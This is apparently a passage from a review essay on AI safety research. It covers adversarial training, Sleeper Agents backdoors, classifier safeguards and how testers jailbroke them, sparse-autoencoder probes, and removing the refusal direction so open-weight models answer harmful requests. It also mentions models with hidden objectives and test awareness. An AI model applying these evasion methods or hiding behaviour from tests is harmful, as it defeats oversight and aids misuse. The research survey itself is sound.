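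Ziegler gives several reasons for the disappointing result. The contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone's throat was cut the day before. As a result, the classifier got little training on blatant ones. It was also too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. And the researchers updated it only once while contractors were using the tool, so a trick that fooled it could keep working for a long time.

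He also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. If so, the doubling overstates how much more robust the classifier became to other attacks.

Ziegler's last criticism is that the task represented the danger poorly. The classifier could fail because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. A larger model would have fixed some of these failures, but researchers would have learned little about alignment. The catastrophes that worry Redwood, such as a model hacking a data centre and feeding false data to its operators, would take great skill. A model capable of this should be able to refrain easily if training gives it the right incentives, so Ziegler remained hopeful about adversarial training. He did not think the project had shown that the method fails, because better choices might have produced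 a better result.

### From stories to chat models

*HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and refusals, also introduced an adversarial training method for chat models. During training, an automated attack kept searching for inputs that got past the model's refusals, and the model learned to refuse those too. This made the model much harder to break with that attack but helped less against other kinds of attack, as Ziegler had suspected of his classifier.

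A harder case is a model that misbehaves on prompts the search doesn't find. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. It then used an adversary to find other prompts that produced the bad behaviour, and trained the models not to misbehave on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Adversarial training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from anyone who didn't know what to look for. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment is evidence about whether adversarial training would remove it, not about how likely such behaviour is to arise.

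Latent adversarial training is one attempt to avoid searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. The adversary alters the model's activations directly, and the model has to learn to behave well anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported that it outperformed HarmBench's method with far less computing and was better at removing planted behaviours whose trigger the researchers treated as unknown. The model trains against a wider range of attacks this way, but still only those the adversary tries.

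In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 recently published defences of various kinds. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Separate classifiers around the model

Some developers now rely less on the model's own refusals and add a separate classifier that reads the conversation and stops the answer if it contains forbidden material. Redwood's earlier system also paired a model with a filter, but a commercial filter can't discard half of all answers, and it must use little enough compute to run on every conversation.

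Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because it generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic reported that the first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test to 4.4%, with only a moderate increase in computing and no statistically significant increase in refusals of ordinary users' requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) judge the first system less favorably. They report that it needed 23% more computing and had a refusal rate of 0.38%, and say that both limited its use in practice. Further testing had also found new ways to get past it.

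Their new system has two stages. A linear probe on the protected model's activations first checks every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Most of the saving in computation comes from running the second stage so rarely, because the probe itself adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

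The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences and end very differently. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, the researchers average the probe's output over 16 tokens, giving a score z̄ₜ at each position *t*, and multiply the loss at that position by

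wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where the sum runs over all positions *s*. If an exchange had just two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, their weights would be about 0.007 and 0.993. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, even if the exchange ends badly. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, a single confident alarm would carry nearly all the weight. That is appropriate, because in use a single alarm stops the answer.

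To test the robustness of four designs, Anthropic paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions that scored at least half as detailed on a rubric as an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing overhead (earlier system = 100) | High-risk failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
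|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the answer with its prompt | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute overhead. If the earlier system's overhead was close to the 23% first reported, the new one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the original 0.38%, although two of the intermediate designs refused less often.

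The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final design and found one high-risk failure, after 30 hours. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. But if failures are treated as a simple random count, a single failure is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, and that range includes the earlier system's rate. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

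Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks (strategies that work across most requests in a given area) for the third design in the table. This took the experts substantial effort and automated tools.

This work continues the cycle of attack and retraining, but the training now goes into a filter with a narrow job. The researchers compared probes with classifiers on some 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, using only those from testers whose attacks had never been used for training, which implies that other testers' attacks had.

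### How long safeguards hold

Outside testers have measured some of this progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts got past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second model's safeguards took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute credits several changes by developers, including better safety training, extra monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

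The institute had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Safeguards outside biology were often much weaker, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models. Models with public weights were especially hard to protect, because anyone can switch off a separate classifier and removing the model's own refusals takes little effort, partly because refusal often depends on a single direction in the activations.

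The figures from 2026 are similar. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article that The Indian Express ran in May 2026, also reports about six hours for the newest ChatGPT, and says the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The difference between six hours for cyber-attacks and seven for biology doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the models and subjects were different.

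By July 2026, developers differed greatly in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

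Yet GPT-5.6 did not withstand experts who could develop new attacks. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI documented that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI describes its own test as a minimum standard.

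For the systems tested so far, experiments have refuted the original claim that repeated adversarial training makes failures rare even against a determined adversary. Redwood accepted that its attempt had failed, and skilled testers have continued to break systems with much stronger defences. Ziegler's reservation still matters, because these results don't rule out success with a far better search on a better-chosen task.

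The experiments support a weaker claim, that training on known failures makes similar ones harder to find and need not make the model worse on ordinary inputs. Redwood and HarmBench both found that models became more resistant to the attacks used in training, so the bet counts as narrowed. The success of separate classifiers supports a different claim, that several layers of defence can increase the expert work needed for misuse from minutes to hours, in the areas where developers have made the effort. All these measurements concern forbidden answers that a tester can recognise by reading them. They don't show whether a model has a hidden behaviour, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, that no tester has yet triggered.

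## Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

If people could interpret a model's activations, they might find hidden behaviours that no tester has triggered. From 2023, many researchers hoped to do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. They bet that features people could understand would help with practical safety tasks, such as detecting deception or harmful requests.

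### Splitting activations into features

An individual neuron, a unit of the network that produces one of the numbers in the activations, often has no single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

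Suppose a model has only two activations but needs three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). Measuring how far the activations extend along each direction gives 2, −1 and −1, and ignoring the negative values leaves the right answer. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and those two features each measure 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out and both activations are zero. So superposition works only when few features are present at once.

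An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)
x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

Here *x* is the list of activations, *z* is a much longer list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*. The W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts. In this formula σ is not the function that produces probabilities in a linear probe. In one common design, it sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. Training reduces

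loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖z‖₀ is the number of features that are not zero, and λ sets the price of using another feature.

In the toy model with λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.4, an SAE that has found the three correct directions reconstructs the input perfectly when only the first feature is present. Its loss is then 0.1, the penalty for one active feature. When the first two features are present, the SAE recovers each at half strength, so the squared error is 0.25, and the penalty for two active features brings the loss to 0.45.

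Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without specifying which features it should find. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers add the labels afterwards, usually from a language model's guess at what the texts that most activate each feature have in common.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. According to the abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a major concern then was that the method might not scale to leading models and so might be of no practical use for AI safety.

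Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) largely dealt with the concern about scale by training SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had learned from text alone. On his blog, Willison picked out one feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise.

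These results made SAEs very popular but didn't test the bet. A feature can be easy to label and still not help detect a model that flatters its users. There is also no list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers mostly scored SAEs on how well they reconstructed activations with few features.

### Known concepts in difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes had a practical advantage on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. To build each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

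Each method was measured by its AUC, the probability that the method scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

To keep luck out of the comparison, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then scored only that method on separate test data. They did this first with the baselines alone and then with the SAE probes added. Any increase in the test score measures the benefit of adding SAE probes.

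With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little from SAEs there. They were more hopeful about difficult conditions, where a probe trained on a few meaningful features might fit fewer accidental patterns in the data than one trained on thousands of raw activations. But SAEs brought no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, or when "yes" examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.

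When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, the validation labels became unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no advantage.

The researchers also changed the kind of input between training and testing on eight datasets, and the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. For example, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature was hardly active on the French phrase, even though SAEs are known for features that work across languages.

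In 2024, a team at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. That team had combined features from every token in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes did better than the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the baseline use every token too, with a probe that learns how much weight to give each one.

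This probably doesn't explain every disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey, points out that studies with positive results also differ in the features they selected and in their classifiers and baselines, so the positive and negative findings need not contradict each other.

The choice of layer may have been unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main experiments on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B because the baselines did best there, and SAE features might be cleaner at another layer. But the researchers also chose the kind of SAE based on average test scores, which should have helped the SAEs a little.

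### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result for detecting harmful requests, a task that matters directly for safety. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

They took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions, and applied one of four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also placed harmful requests, unchanged, inside harmless tasks such as counting the words, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming vocabulary. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

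An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained them further on real chats. This closed only about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

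The baseline was too close to perfect for any SAE to beat it by a visible margin, so the experiment could only show whether SAEs matched it. They did worse, and Smith and colleagues can't say why. Their SAEs may have learned the concept badly, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE might have done worse than the baseline.

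Although the team had released a large public collection of SAEs, it now gave SAE research lower priority. It said that this experiment alone would not have justified the decision, but that several other groups had also found negative results and the few successes were in rather contrived settings. It still expected SAEs to be useful sometimes, but not to transform the field. The baseline had done so well that the team recommended it for low-compute monitoring.

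### AxBench

Both these studies concern detection. Researchers also hoped to use features to steer a model by changing its activations as it generates text, so that a chosen concept appears in the output. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford tested both uses on two layers of each of two Gemma models.

The 500 concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own features, which ought to have favoured SAEs. A language model wrote examples containing each concept, and the competing methods could learn from 144 examples per concept. The detection test included misleading texts, such as ones that used a relevant word in another sense. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output rated 2, 2 and 1 scored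 1.5, and an output with any rating of 0 scored 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
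| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAEs' poor score on detection came from bad labels. When the researchers used the examples to choose a feature, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed with a different label. Even then, the SAE did no better than a linear probe at any of the four layers, which makes it less likely that Kantamneni and colleagues picked an unlucky layer. The SAE also barely outperformed a classifier that counts words and doesn't use the activations.

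The steering result counts less against SAEs in particular, because linear probes did even worse and nearly every method that edits activations performed much worse than prompting. Wu and colleagues say that the SAEs' scores partly reflect the limitations of automatic labelling.

Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in May 2026. They matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on a language model's guesses. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

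This is a real improvement, but on an easier task. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that matched some tag well, whereas AxBench started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests they were simpler. The LoRA figure came from the original concepts, so the two methods were never tested on the same list. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is a slightly unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts, but a developer who wants a result would use the prompt anyway.

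### Why better reconstruction did not help

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers found SAE designs that reconstructed activations much better with the same number of features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on their probing tasks. The newer ones seemed to do slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This may be because SAEs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, which adds up every discrepancy in the activations and so mostly rewards capturing large and common patterns. If the direction for harmful intent accounted for a hypothetical 0.1% of the variation, an SAE could capture 99% of the variation and still miss that direction entirely. The probe that Smith and colleagues trained on reconstructed activations lost information in this general way.

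The penalty on each extra active feature causes another problem, called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for dogs. When the text mentions a dog, the SAE can reconstruct the activations with one fewer active feature if the "dog" feature also carries the information about animals. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate on dogs, so anyone who relies on its label to detect animals will miss them. Smith and colleagues count absorption among the known flaws of SAEs, along with weak activations that don't fit a feature's label.

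Kantamneni and colleagues also found that less sparse SAEs, which use more features at a time, made better probes. Even direct measures of interpretability can mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features each stand for a particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features do all the real reconstruction. Its features would look highly interpretable on average. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active often, which would expose the problem.

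### Was probing the right test?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued in an exchange about the DeepMind results that these experiments test whether a classifier works better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. He had never seen a strong reason to expect that it would, and wrote that even a perfect SAE might not yield probes that generalise better. He would consider it a fair test if a person chose which features the classifier could use based on what those features mean.

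Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, with a language model in place of the person. The model used feature labels to rank the top eight features in three tasks by relevance, so that the researchers could drop the irrelevant ones. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. Those gains are small compared with the SAE probes' losses when the data changed, and in the "living room" task the remaining feature was relevant but responded only to English text. The test covered only three tasks, though, and the labels were often wrong.

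Another commenter on the DeepMind post objects that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept when researchers already have clean examples of it. An SAE has to learn its features without labeled examples, and it loses some information in the process. It may also have learned the model's own version of "harmful intent", which could differ slightly from the one in the dataset. They suggest testing whether SAE features predict what the model will do next, such as refusing a request.

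In the exchange with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers wrote that he would have been happy if SAEs had come close to the probes, but that the size of the gap suggests SAEs failed to find the right concepts. This seems fair for commercial systems, whose operators want to detect harmful requests as people understand them, whatever the cause of the mismatch. But the cause matters a good deal for whether people could learn something new from SAEs.

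### Finding what nobody was looking for

A linear probe needs examples of what it should detect, and there aren't any for an unforeseen problem. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that SAEs are still useful for discovering unknown concepts, despite their failures with known ones. For instance, an auditor might use them to find which concepts bias a model's output.

There is some evidence that SAEs can help researchers find flaws in a dataset. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to represent question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team fixed the data and doubts that it would have caught the error with linear probes alone. The fix also helped the linear probes that later beat the SAEs, so the final comparison somewhat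 understates what SAEs contributed.

Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to find problems in two datasets. In a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, a punctuation feature revealed that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar often didn't match the official labels. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label a quarter of the time. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature did considerably better than logistic regression.

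But the researchers could have made both discoveries without an SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it was most active, and found punctuation again. Most of the sentences where the ordinary grammar probe disagreed with the labels were also ungrammatical. SAEs were more convenient because public collections already have labels for the features. They can also show several patterns at once, whereas a probe gives a single direction, so an SAE might still find the second or third most important pattern.

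The most ambitious test of discovery was Anthropic's auditing game, published in March 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools they used. Marks, who worked on the game, later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, was a good baseline. He took this mostly as evidence that people can learn more than he had thought without looking inside a model, and that studying model internals by any method is therefore somewhat less important.

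Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of such work to finding unexpected problems. He thinks most of it lies in controlling a model's internal computation when no data can isolate the part that needs changing. He and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They corrected it by finding and removing the SAE features that concerned gender, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder cases, but he still thinks few other methods could be applied to them at all.

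### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours quotes him as "a big convert to probes", and its interviewer Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". Under this approach, researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing. They develop something more complicated only if those fail. They may still explore out of curiosity, but within a time limit and with a measurable task at the end. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's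 work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. In that work, simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world, especially before he had worked it out. The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks the approach serves neither of two goals well, and that researchers should commit to one of them, either understanding the machine or getting better results on the chosen metric.

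The history of SAEs supports Nanda's side of this argument, at least for work that people justify by its usefulness. Linear probes had existed since 2016, so anyone could have compared SAEs with them in 2023. The large comparisons came more than a year later, after researchers had designed at least half a dozen new kinds of SAE and judged them mostly by reconstruction. But the commenter's point still holds for work meant to improve understanding, which comparing classifiers doesn't measure.

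Experiments have refuted the claim that SAE features are better than raw activations for detecting a concept when people already have examples of it. The two probing studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both, but Wu and colleagues at Stanford reached the same result. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found linear probes better than SAEs at detecting deception. These results cover the SAEs available by early 2025, mostly on open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

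Experiments so far support the claim about steering only in a weaker form, in which well-chosen features work about as well as fine-tuning that uses little compute, but not as well as a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen support this weaker claim, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had already reported in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features. Whether SAEs can find dangerous behaviour that nobody suspected is still an open question. A convincing test would be another auditing game in which teams with SAEs compete against teams with probes and a good search tool, and the hidden problem leaves no trace in the training data that a search could find.

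## A single direction for refusal, and steering by activations

Steering pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction while the model is writing. The bet was that high-level behaviours, such as honesty or refusal, correspond to simple directions, and that adding or removing one changes the behaviour predictably. If so, developers could correct a model without retraining it. Steering also tests whether the network uses a direction, which a linear probe alone can't show because it only reads the activations.

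### From one pair of words to hundreds of examples

The simplest version of activation steering needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the second word's activations from the first's. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued some other text. Given "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered and a declaration of love when steered.

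When GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was steered with a direction for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of its texts contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect on toxic language was much smaller. A later version of the paper reports that steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in one model and from 0.114 to 0.108 in another, but also made the text somewhat less fluent.

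Subtracting a model's activations for one word from its activations for another captures every difference between the two words, including unintended ones. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of contrasting pairs to cancel much of this noise. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider research area and applies its methods to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides such work into reading (finding how a model represents a concept) and control (changing that representation to alter the output).

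Averaging over many examples gives the difference-in-means vector,

r = (average of h over examples with the property) − (average of h over examples without it),

where *h* is the list of activations at a chosen point in the model. Take a toy model with two activations. Suppose two friendly messages give (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two hostile ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so r = (3, 4). This vector has length 5, and dividing by the length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

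Suppose a new message has activations h = (2, 1). They extend 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along this direction. Adding *r* moves them to (5, 5), which is 7 units along. Removing the direction instead subtracts the original 2 units, giving (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along r̂, and the component at right angles to r̂ is unchanged.

The average friendly message is 6.4 units along and the average hostile one 1.4. Adding *r* to a message already at 6.4 would take it to 11.4, well beyond any of the examples. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises contrastive activation addition because the fixed addition does not depend on how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same strength of steering can have different results in different contexts.

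### Removing and adding refusal

Refusal is convenient to test because anyone can see whether a model has refused. But steering it was not certain to work. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that contrastive activation addition had changed Llama 2's refusals in multiple-choice answers but not in free-form text.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors between harmful and harmless requests. They picked the most effective vector using separate validation prompts, then tested it on new requests.

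Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction, the refusal rates fell sharply, and a separate classifier found unsafe content in the answers. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The removal and addition results together are good evidence that the models' own refusals depend on this direction. Removal alone might have stopped refusals by damaging the model in some general way, and addition alone might only have shown that an outsider can force a refusal.

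General damage was also small. In the largest model from each family, scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original model's. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

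The effect of removing the direction varied by model and prompt. Without the direction, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 HarmBench requests, but to only 4.4% when the prompt included the model's default instructions, which contain safety guidelines. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Something other than this direction can apparently sustain most refusals in the Llama 2 family.

The direction also helped explain a known kind of jailbreak, in which an attacker appends apparently meaningless text to a request. In a small Qwen model, one such string reduced the activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. This was one string on one model, and Arditi and colleagues don't claim a full explanation. They describe their paper as an existence proof, and say the direction might represent "harm" or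 "danger" rather than refusal.

### What the replications varied

Other groups soon obtained the same effect on newer models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used the difference-in-means vector as a baseline for Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. The vector again suppressed refusals, although for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate vectors had too many side effects to be usable.

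Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages besides English and tested models from four families. Removing a direction computed from English prompts made the models comply far more often in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to near or above 90% in every language where the models had previously refused reliably. The direction therefore can't just represent English phrases such as "I'm sorry".

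Yoruba was the exception, because the models had hardly learned to refuse in it. Even before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of the harmful requests. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, working at the same university as Wang, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Qwen 2.5 14B already complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests in Belarusian and around nine in ten in the other two. Since a rate that is already high can't rise much, Ivanova measured the share of the remaining room that an intervention used up:

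Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

where *c* is the compliance rate. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, so Δ = 0.75 / 0.76, or about 0.99. Removing the direction computed from Bashkir prompts had the wrong effect in Bashkir itself, with Δ = −1.30. The Tajik direction did nothing in Tajik, yet it raised compliance in Belarusian to 0.72, so such directions are unreliable rather than useless. This is roughly what the method should produce, because a comparison of harmful with harmless prompts can reveal refusal only if the model refuses the harmful ones.

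Reasoning models are a harder case because they write out a chain of thought before answering, and the decision to refuse could form anywhere along it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Removing a refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. This is not an independent replication, since Arditi also worked on the earlier result, but he had little reason to make that result look weaker.

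Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the written reasoning from the activations. They took 100 harmful requests that one reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek's outputs, had refused, and steered it away from refusal in several ways:

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
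| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

Steering worked better without the original reasoning, so that reasoning evidently helped maintain the refusal. Reasoning from a steered run also had an effect without any change to the activations. Yang and colleagues tested only this model and did not check which parts of the reasoning mattered.

Some researchers now use the refusal direction to measure model activations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes the direction for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then measures how closely the activations for different questions align with it. The newest models in these replications date from 2025.

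### How many directions there are

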